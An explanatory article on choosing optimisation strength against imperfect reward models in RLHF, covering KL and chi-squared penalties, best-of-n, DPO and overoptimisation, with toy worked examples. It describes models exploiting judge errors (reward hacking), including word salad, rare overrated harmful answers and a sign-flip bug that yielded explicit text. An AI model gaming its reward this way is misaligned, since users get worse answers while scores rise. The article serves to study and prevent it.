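# Choosing how strongly to optimise a language model against an imperfect judge

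## What is being chosen, and why the judge's score cannot settle it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers train it first on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. They usually then tune it further so that its answers score well with a judge. In the best-known form of this tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The judge can also be another language model that grades answers, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points attached. All of these are proxy judges. Developers want the tuning to bring true benefit to the model's users, but the judge's score is what they can compute millions of times. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this score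 "at best a proxy objective".

Someone then has to decide how strongly to optimise the model against that score. If the optimisation is weak, most of the information in the judge goes unused. Strong optimisation moves the model far from its starting point, and the model eventually exploits the judge's mistakes.

### Where the score comes from

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built a typical reward model. They showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, recorded which one each person preferred, and trained a network to give every summary a single score. Under the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. An answer that scores one point higher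 than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these predictions, so the score has no natural zero.

Each step introduces errors. People disagree about which summary is better. In this project the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with their hired labellers 77% of the time. The network is also trained on comparisons for only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts and answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that many different scoring functions fit such data perfectly, and that almost all of them misrepresent the reward that people's choices reflect. Nobody has access to that reward. After tuning, a developer can verify that the estimated reward went up, but this may mean little if the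 estimate is wrong for the answers the model now gives.

### Drift, and a price on it

The reference model is the model as it stood before the tuning. The usual measure of how far the tuned model $\pi$ has moved from it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, or drift, written $D$:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To estimate $D$, we draw many answers from the tuned model, divide each answer's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the reference model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. This requires only the log-probabilities that the two models assign to the sampled answers. $D$ is measured in nats. At $D=0$ the two models behave identically. At 1 nat the tuned model's answers are, on a geometric average, 2.7 times more likely than under the reference model, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times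 more likely.

KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two models changes its value. In the direction used here, as Lambert explains, the penalty is large when the tuned model gives high probability to answers that the reference model gave very little. $D$ covers a whole answer, so length matters when comparing studies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) held drift at 6 nats when tuning for vivid description and 10 nats when tuning for positive sentiment, in continuations only 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Over a page of text, 10 nats would be a much smaller change per word.

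The standard objective charges for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ is a price in judge points per nat, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use some form of this penalty. The problem has an exact solution, the exponential tilt:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

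For any candidate model $\pi$, the objective can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_\beta$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi$ equals the tilt and positive otherwise, so the tilt maximises the objective. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this argument and notes that the second term is exactly how far a model that misses the tilt falls short of the maximum. (That paper, like several others, writes $\beta$ for the inverse quantity, so a large $\beta$ there means strong optimisation.) The formula for the tilt is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) remarks that researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered results from control theory.

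Under the tilt, every $\beta$ points of score multiply an answer's weight by $e$. The effect of $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the scores, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's answers, and on that scale used $\beta=0.1$ for summarising news articles and $0.03$ for Reddit posts. Neither value would have the same effect with a judge whose scores had a different spread.

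A developer may prefer to cap drift outright and maximise the score under the cap. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that this also leads to the tilt, with $\beta$ set so that the drift equals the cap. Choosing $\beta$ therefore amounts to choosing a cap on drift.

### How developers set the strength

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The usual algorithm in the RLHF literature is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its clipping rule, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band around 1. Clipping is easily confused with the drift penalty (the $\beta$ term), which restrains the model's total departure. Clipping restrains only a single update,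 measured from the model just before that update, so thousands of small updates can still add up to a large departure.

Training length matters too. The tuned model starts as a copy of the reference model, so $D$ starts at zero, and a run that stops early may not reach the tilt that its $\beta$ defines. For one artificial task, Ziegler and colleagues could compute the highest reward possible at a given drift. After 2 million sampled continuations, their models' reward was still clearly below this optimum, but further training largely closed the gap. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds also sometimes ended at quite different values of $D$. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target drift and let a controller adjust $\beta$ by at most 2% per training step, raising it when drift was above the target and lowering it when drift was below.

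Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. It runs the tilt formula backwards: if a tuned model is the tilt for some score, then the score must be $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt compete, so the model can learn directly from recorded choices, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other:

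$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ sets how far the probabilities must move to express a given preference. To represent a 73% preference, the gap between the two log-ratios must reach $1/\beta$, which is 1 nat at $\beta=1$ and 10 nats at $\beta=0.1$. The tuned model now contains the proxy judge, which is still fitted to the same limited set of human choices.

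Best-of-n requires no training. The developer draws $n$ answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the drift is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 0.19 nats at $n=2$, 1.8 at $n=16$ and 5.9 at $n=1000$. Drift grows slowly, while computation grows in proportion to $n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when individual answers are so improbable that $n$ draws rarely contain a repeat. In the paper's counterexample, the model has two equally likely answers, so drift can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes. The formula is probably fine for long free text, but it can badly overstate drift for yes-or-no questions.

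### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is useless, with a judge score of 0 and a true benefit of 0. Answer B is good, with a score of 1 and a benefit of 1. Answer C is harmful, with a benefit of −1, but the judge gives it a score of 2. The reference model produces C only one time in a hundred.

At $\beta=0.5$ the tilt multiplies B's probability by $e^2$ and C's by $e^4$. The weights become 0.70, 2.14 and 0.55, and dividing each by their sum gives 21%, 63% and 16%. The other rows follow the same way.

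| Setting | A | B | C | Mean judge score | Mean true benefit | D (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.5 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | 34% | 64% | 1.63 | −0.30 | 2.68 |

Mild optimisation works well because B is common and C is rare, so most of the probability that leaves A goes to B. But as $\beta$ shrinks, C's extra point multiplies its probability relative to B's by a growing factor. True benefit peaks at about 0.50, near $\beta=0.63$, and below roughly $\beta=0.37$ the tuned model is worse than the one the developer started with. Past the peak, the score keeps rising while benefit falls. This is called overoptimisation, and experiments with real models have found curves of this shape.

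The judge's score cannot show when optimisation has gone too far, because the setting with the highest score is the strongest one available. Under the tilt, the mean score rises with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the score among the model's answers, which cannot be negative. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the mean score approaches 2 and the model gives the harmful answer every time. In best-of-n, an extra draw can raise the highest score found but never lower it. Subtracting the penalty first does not help, because a smaller $\beta$ reduces the penalty for the same amount of drift. The best attainable value of the penalised objective therefore rises from 0.45 at $\beta=1$ to 0.61 at $0.5$ and 0.96 at $0.25$.

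If C's true benefit were 2 instead of −1 and nothing else changed, the judge would be exactly right and the strongest setting would be best. The score and drift columns would still be the same. A developer who looks only at those columns therefore cannot tell which case they are in, and needs evidence about benefit that does not come from the judge.

Knowing the drift does not pin down the benefit either. Go back to the harmful C and use best-of-8 on the same three answers. The drift comes to 0.96 nats, the mean score to 1.02 and the true benefit to 0.79. The tilt with the same drift has a higher score, 1.08, and a benefit of only 0.40. The size of that gap is an accident of these particular numbers, but the tilt is "optimal" only in the sense that no other model gets more *judge score* for its drift. (Best-of-n has its own cliff: at $n=100$ the benefit is −0.27.)

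### Two separate reasons for restraint

The example illustrates the better-known reason for holding back, which is that a judge becomes less reliable as answers become less familiar. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of the kinds of answer available at the time. Strong optimisation then moves the language model towards different kinds of answer and selects for high scores, so it favours answers that the judge overrates. Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the model near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of Amazon reviews as the judge, with no penalty, their model wrote word salad along the lines of "Love this ride instantly tightly". Collecting fresh human comparisons of the new answers can remedy this problem without weaker optimisation. In their summarisation experiments,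 Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a run.

The other reason would remain even with a flawless judge, because drift can damage things that the reference model already did well and that the score does not cover. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give variety as an example. Maximising the score alone produces a model that puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, and they argue that nobody would want this even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. A judge that scores one answer at a time cannot reward a good spread of answers. They concede that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the best output, but reply that the spread still carries useful information about the model's uncertainty. They treat the reference model as a prior, the score as evidence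 and the tilt as the Bayesian posterior, so on their account ignoring the prior is a mistake however good the evidence is.

Optimisation can also damage skills on unrelated tasks, because the same weights serve every prompt. Beirami and colleagues treat a small $D$ as a sign that the reference model's capabilities have largely survived, and Lambert reviews experiments that link drift with forgetting. Best-of-n is safer in this respect because it doesn't change the weights.

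Sometimes the gap in the judge's coverage is deliberate. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to rate only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A bug in their code later showed that the penalty guarantees little else. The bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model soon came to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent prose.

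The two reasons can also lead to different choices of $\beta$. A more accurate judge makes it safer to trust high scores on unfamiliar answers, which is a reason to use a smaller $\beta$. But it does not protect abilities that the judge never scores, and preserving those may require a larger $\beta$ than the judge's accuracy alone would.

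## What theory says about gain, drift and the judge's errors

Limiting a model's drift from the reference model also limits how much it can improve. For a given limit on drift, the maximum improvement depends only on how true benefit varies among the reference model's answers, so the same maximum applies to every judge and tuning method. How much of that improvement a developer gets depends on the judge's errors, since some kinds slow the gain and others reverse it.

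### The most that drift can buy

The argument reuses the fact behind the exponential tilt, which is that no model can push the penalised objective above $\beta\log Z$. The proof works for any function of the answers, so we can put true benefit $b$ where the judge's score used to be. Write $\bar b$ for the reference model's mean benefit. Then for every model $\pi$ and every positive number $\beta$,

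$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[b]-\bar b\;\le\;\beta D+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{(b-\bar b)/\beta}\right].$$

This is the entropy inequality. Its last term is large when the reference model sometimes gives exceptionally good answers. Benefit is *sub-Gaussian* with scale $\sigma$ if $\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\lambda(b-\bar b)}]\le\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $\lambda$, which roughly means that extreme answers are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. (This $\sigma$ is a scale and has nothing to do with the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model.) In that case the last term is at most $\sigma^2/2\beta$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2D}$, which gives

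$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[b]-\bar b\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2D}.$$

Mroueh (2024) proves this ceiling in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and stresses that no better algorithm can break it. Half a nat of drift can raise the benefit by at most one $\sigma$, 2 nats by at most two, and 8 nats by at most four, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the drift. The same inequality applied to $-b$ shows that drift $D$ can never lower the benefit by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, so a cap on drift limits the damage a bad judge can do to any sub-Gaussian benefit.

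Best-of-n comes close to the ceiling when benefit is normally distributed and the judge is perfect. Best-of-16 gains 1.77σ on average, against a ceiling of 1.92σ at its drift of 1.8 nats, and best-of-1000 gains 3.24σ against a ceiling of 3.44σ. For rewards between 0 and some maximum $R$, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the ceiling as $R\sqrt{D/2}$. On a scale from 0 to 1, this allows a gain of 0.5 at half a nat. If mean benefit starts at 0.5, it cannot rise by more than that anyway, so the bound adds no constraint at higher drift. Mroueh also shows that if the reference model produces excellent answers more often than a normal distribution would, the ceiling has an extra term proportional to $D$, which allows larger gains from strong optimisation.

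*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions exactly determines the gain in the judge's score under the tilt. The true gain equals the covariance, among the reference model's answers, between benefit and the factor by which tuning multiplies each answer's probability. The ceiling alone gives no reason to stop optimising, because $\sqrt D$ keeps rising. Any best strength short of the maximum must therefore come from the judge's errors or the side effects of drift.

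### Independent error slows the gain and never reverses it

The simplest model of a flawed judge adds noise. Suppose the score is $r=b+e$, where benefit $b$ and error $e$ are independent and normally distributed among the reference model's answers, with variances $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The tilt multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which splits into one factor for benefit and one for error. Each factor shifts its own distribution. Mean benefit rises by $\sigma_b^2/\beta$, mean error rises by $\sigma_e^2/\beta$, and the drift is $(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2)/2\beta^2$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

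$$\text{true gain}=\rho\,\sigma_b\sqrt{2D},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and benefit. The share of the judge's reported gain that is real is $\rho^2$. If errors vary as much as benefit does, half of the reported gain is real, and the true gain is 71% of the ceiling at every drift. A developer with this judge would be disappointed by the size of the improvement, but would never make the answers worse on average by pushing harder. The only reason for restraint would be damage to things that the score does not cover.

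Whenever error is independent of benefit and the tilt exists, mean benefit can only rise as $\beta$ shrinks, because the factor $e^{b/\beta}$ acts on benefit alone. This holds even if the distributions aren't normal. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that mean benefit rises without limit if benefit has no upper bound and both benefit and error have light tails (explained below). So when true benefit starts to fall in an experiment, this kind of independent error cannot be the explanation.

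Kwa and colleagues suspect that the usual cause is dependence between error and benefit. Surprisingly little dependence is enough. In one of their examples, benefit is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores an answer exactly right if its benefit is outside the range −1 to 1, and adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 if it is inside. The judge is therefore right on average at every level of benefit, so checking for bias at each level would not reveal a problem. Among answers that score above 1, the mean benefit is about 0.74. Among those that score above 4, it is only about 0.32, because a score that high almost always comes from a mediocre answer with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the mean benefit approaches 0 as the threshold rises without limit. It should approach 1, because answers near the top of the noisy range need a smaller error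 to reach the threshold, but that is still a small gain for unlimited selection.

Mroueh obtains a formula that resembles the rise and fall seen in experiments, with a $\sqrt D$ term minus a term that grows with a KL divergence. The formula is limited as an explanation because it assumes that the judge's overestimate grows at least in proportion to that divergence, which is more or less what one would like to predict. It is also only an upper bound on the true gain, and the divergence in the second term is that of the model tuned on true benefit, a model no developer has.

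### Errors at the top of the judge's scale

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask which errors matter most. They measure each answer's gold reward by its rank among the reference model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so the reference model averages 0.5. The judge shuffles these ranks in some fixed way. Because shuffling leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged, drift depends only on $\beta$, and judges with different errors can be compared at exactly the same drift. The tuned model's mean gold reward is

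$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du},$$

where $g(u)$ is the gold reward of the answer to which the judge gives score $u$. The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ does all the work. At $\beta=0.1$, which is a drift of 1.3 nats, 63% of the tuned model's answers come from the judge's top tenth and under 1% from its bottom half.

A perfect judge at this setting gives a mean gold reward of 0.90. The mean is still 0.90 if the judge ranks the worse half of the answers in exactly the reverse order, but it drops to 0.60 if the judge reverses the better half instead. Reversing the better half also causes overoptimisation, with gold reward peaking at about 0.63, near 0.6 nats, and then falling back towards 0.5 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

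Zhang and colleagues also consider a judge that ranks the top tenth correctly and reverses the other nine tenths. At $\beta=0.5$, optimising against this judge gives a gold reward of 0.45, slightly worse than the reference model's. With stronger optimisation, at $\beta=0.02$ (2.9 nats), gold reward is 0.97, against 0.98 for a perfect judge. A developer who saw the loss at $\beta=0.5$ and decided to optimise less would therefore miss the gain from optimising more.

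These results assume that the judge has no noise, so answers of equal quality always receive equal scores. Ranks also don't show how bad an answer is, so a useless answer and a dangerous one may sit next to each other at the bottom. "Errors among the worst answers" means that the judge confuses bad answers with one another. A bad answer that receives a top score is an error at the top of the judge's scale, and strong optimisation will find it.

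*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A model has five possible answers, and two judges make different mistakes about them.

| Answer | Reference probability | True benefit | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
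| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates two rare answers, d and e. Judge B is nearly right about everything except a, the commonest answer, which is worthless and gets the highest score. The exponential tilt then gives these means:

| Setting | Score from A | True benefit under A | Score from B | True benefit under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
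| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

With judge A, true benefit peaks at 0.67 near $\beta=0.16$ and then falls. With judge B, it falls from the first step, so no positive strength is safe. The scores from both judges rise steadily throughout.

Whether benefit rises or falls at the start of optimisation depends on how score and benefit are correlated among the reference model's ordinary answers. The correlation is 0.93 for judge A and −0.43 for judge B. Judge B's defect is easier to discover, because people who rated a few dozen typical answers would notice that half of them were worthless and yet scored 0.90. The same check would find little wrong with judge A, but stronger optimisation against it would still make the model's answers worse.

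Wahi uses another small example to show that drift alone does not measure exposure to such errors. A model that moved 0.28 nats ends up with a mean overestimate of at most 0.33, while one that moved only 0.013 nats reaches 0.40 because it moved towards the overrated answer. Wahi chose the numbers in these examples, and no real language models were involved, but the examples do rule out any general law that optimising against a proxy judge must first help and then harm.

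### When errors have heavy tails

In the results so far, a small drift means a small change in the mean score. Kwa and colleagues show that this fails if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose that among the reference model's answers, the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-2}$, for every $t$ from 1 upwards. One answer in a hundred scores above 10, and one in a trillion scores above a million. Now tune the model so that it gives one of those one-in-a-trillion answers with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. The drift is

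$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\log 0.999\;\approx\;0.0207-0.0010\;\approx\;0.02\text{ nats}.$$

The mean score rises by at least about 1,000, because a thousandth of the answers now score above a million. It rises by about 2,000 if the added probability is spread across the tail in its original proportions. True benefit barely changes, because 999 answers in 1,000 come from almost the same distribution as before. If the enormous scores are errors, the remaining answer may be ordinary or useless. If benefit is sub-Gaussian, the ceiling above limits its gain to 0.2σ for so little drift.

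This works because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare the target answers are. Making the target a thousand times rarer adds less than 7 nats for each answer moved, and in a heavy tail the scores grow faster than that. Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, for any heavy-tailed judge, some model has an arbitrarily high mean score and arbitrarily little drift. The normalising sum $Z$ of the tilt is then infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however large $\beta$ is. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

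Such models exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think score and drift would more likely grow together in an ordinary penalised run. They worry more about setups that hold drift at a fixed target, as the controller of Ziegler and colleagues did. In those setups, a model that already scores very highly may raise its score most by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other outputs get worse.

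They also tested whether real reward models have such tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores, and Starling's scores on the written texts, looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with the highest possible score. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average for Llama's texts but was extremely improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of drift and raise the mean score by about 0.02.

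This is reassuring about those two models but weak evidence about judges in general, since the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and a judge's errors could change with its size or training. Strictly speaking, no judge of texts of limited length has a heavy tail, because there are only finitely many texts. Heavy tails still matter if scores behave like one over the range that optimisation can reach. Scores from a rubric that awards between 0 and 1 cannot do so, and clipping any judge's scores removes the danger. Clipping has a drawback where true benefit is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which would learn to ignore very large gains and losses.

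Wahi's judge A keeps its scores between 0 and 1 and still causes overoptimisation, so bounded scores prevent only the catastrophic version.

### Charging for rarity itself

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio where KL divergence averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1.$$

In the heavy-tail example, the favoured answers become a billion times more likely and make up a thousandth of the output, so the chi-squared divergence is about a million. If the divergence were limited to 1, the model could give these answers at most one time in a million, and the mean score would rise by about 2 instead of about 2,000.

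The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality explains this protection. Tuning can shift the mean of the score, the benefit, the error or any other quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times that quantity's standard deviation among the reference model's answers. This bound holds for any distribution with finite variance. It therefore covers a tail of $t^{-2.5}$ but not the borderline case $t^{-2}$, where the variance is infinite.

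Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true benefit. They assume only that score and benefit have a positive correlation $\rho$ among the reference model's answers. Measure both in standard deviations. The score is then $\rho$ times the benefit plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with benefit. Tuning can raise that remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and so

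$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\text{judge's gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with both gains in standard deviations. The errors don't have to be independent, normal or small.

For judge A in Wahi's example, the chi-squared bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.28 on the original scale at $\beta=0.2$, where the actual gain is 0.35. At $\beta=0.05$ the lower bound is just below zero, while the actual gain is still 0.09. Wahi also gives a comparable bound based on KL divergence. If all errors lie in an interval of width $M$, the mean overestimate grows by at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$. For judge A at $\beta=0.2$ this allows an overestimate of 0.69, which is more than the judge's reported gain of 0.45, so it doesn't guarantee any true gain. The comparison favours the chi-squared bound because it assumes that the correlation is very high (0.93) and that the developer knows it.

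The guarantee leads to a new objective, which is to maximise the score minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the scores times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At $\rho=0.9$, $\lambda$ is 0.44 standard deviations, and at $\rho=0.5$ it is 0.87. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. This formula for how hard to optimise uses $\rho$, which a developer can measure by having people rate a sample of the reference model's answers. If the guarantee's lower bound is above zero, true benefit has improved. However, Laidlaw and colleagues caution that nothing ensures the bound can be pushed far above zero, and they prove that an improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

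They tested the idea on language models, with a large reward model standing in for true benefit and a smaller one as the judge. The reference model had a true reward of 16.37, and tuning without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. These are medians over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared. Using a penalty mattered much more than which of the two it was, since the gap of 0.13 between them is smaller than the spread among the KL runs. Chi-squared runs were more consistent, and across the experiments they tended to do well over a wider range of penalty weights, which may be the more useful property for someone who must choose a weight in advance. The comparison chose the best weight for each method using the true reward, which is not available in practice.

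In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the overoptimisation seen when learning from a fixed set of comparisons arises because existing methods waste data, rather than because the comparisons include only some kinds of answer. Their analysis uses coverage, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, which equals $1+\chi^2$ and measures how well the reference model's answers, from which the comparisons come, represent those of another model $\pi$. Without adequate caution, the number of comparisons needed for a good result depends on the *worst-covered* model that training could choose, since the judge's largest errors may lie there. Huang and colleagues prove that with a chi-squared penalty, this number depends only on the coverage of the model one hopes to match. The tuned model therefore competes with any well-covered alternative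 and is never much worse than the reference.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. When an answer has become much more likely, the ratio is the larger term, so a modest recorded preference no longer leads to a very large change in probability. The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that true rewards are bounded. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the same guarantee for general preferences, which may be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A).

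One drawback of chi-squared limits is that they can't distinguish a rare exploit from a rare success. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a model that always solves it has a drift of 14 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a million, so a limit that blocks the heavy-tail trick also blocks this improvement. The divergence is also hard to estimate, because a few answers with huge probability ratios can dominate the average. Chi-squared limits also offer little protection against errors on common answers. With judge B, a model that always gives the worthless answer has a chi-squared divergence of only 1.

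For best-of-n, Mroueh bounds the chi-squared divergence by $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$. Drift grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so a developer who watches drift alone may underestimate a move from 100 to 1,000 draws, which raises the chi-squared bound about tenfold. Aminian and colleagues describe other work that proves best-of-n overoptimises at large $n$ when the judge's error stays fixed, and that uses a chi-squared penalty as the remedy. They study a softer version of best-of-n, which picks at random among the $n$ draws but favours those with high scores.

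### Stopping when the path bends

A different approach keeps the objective as it is and ends training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to derive a rule for when to stop. It describes each possible model by a list of how often the model takes each action in each situation. All such lists form a many-sided solid, and expected reward is a linear function on it. The judge's score and the true benefit each increase fastest in some direction, with an angle between the two directions.

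If the angle is below 90 degrees, moving straight along the judge's direction also raises true benefit until the path hits a face of the solid, where some frequency has reached zero. The path then has to turn and run along the face. This new direction still raises the judge's score, but it may lower true benefit.

Wahi's judge A can illustrate the bend if we treat the five probabilities as the list. The tilt follows a different path and never brings a probability to zero. The angle between judge A and true benefit is 69 degrees. Moving straight along the judge's direction takes probability mostly from the worthless answer a and raises mean benefit from 0.31 to 0.47, at which point a has probability zero. The best remaining way to raise the score is to take probability from b, a decent answer, and give most of it to d and e, and mean benefit starts to fall.

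If the developer knows that the angle between judge and truth is at most $\theta$, only steps within $90°-\theta$ of the judge's direction are certain to help. The stopping rule is therefore to end training when the path bends further than that. With $\theta=69°$, the limit is 21 degrees. The path in the example bends 59 degrees, so the rule stops training at precisely the right moment. However, it will often stop training too soon, because it must protect against every possible truth within $\theta$ of the judge, not just the actual one.

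Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often the problem arises. They generated small grid worlds, random decision processes and decision trees, paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances, and optimised the proxies at increasing strength. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. These were artificial problems, and there is no reason to expect the same frequency in language models. The geometry also transfers imperfectly to language models, because the angle counts every possible answer equally, however unlikely. The correlation used by Laidlaw and colleagues instead weights answers by how often the reference model gives them. For judge A, the angle is 69 degrees (a cosine of 0.35), while the correlation is 0.93. Nearly all of a language model's possible answers are gibberish, so the angle would depend mostly on gibberish and would be a poor basis for deciding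 when to stop.

### What the developer would have to know

Each of these results requires some information about the judge's errors. The noise model needs independence, the chi-squared penalty needs a correlation, and the stopping rule needs an angle. Analyses that set a drift budget from the amount of comparison data, or a threshold for $n$ in best-of-n, need similar information. Without it, a developer can't use any of these results to calculate the right $\beta$.

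A few hundred human ratings of the reference model's answers would be enough to estimate the correlation fairly well and to spot a judge like B easily. The errors that matter under strong optimisation are much harder to find, because a model with drift $D$ may give only answers of a kind that the reference model produces with probability $e^{-D}$. At 6 nats that is about one answer in 400, and at 10 nats about one in 22,000. Even in Wahi's tiny example, someone who checked 200 answers from the reference model would have a 37% chance of never seeing answer e, which judge A scores highest.

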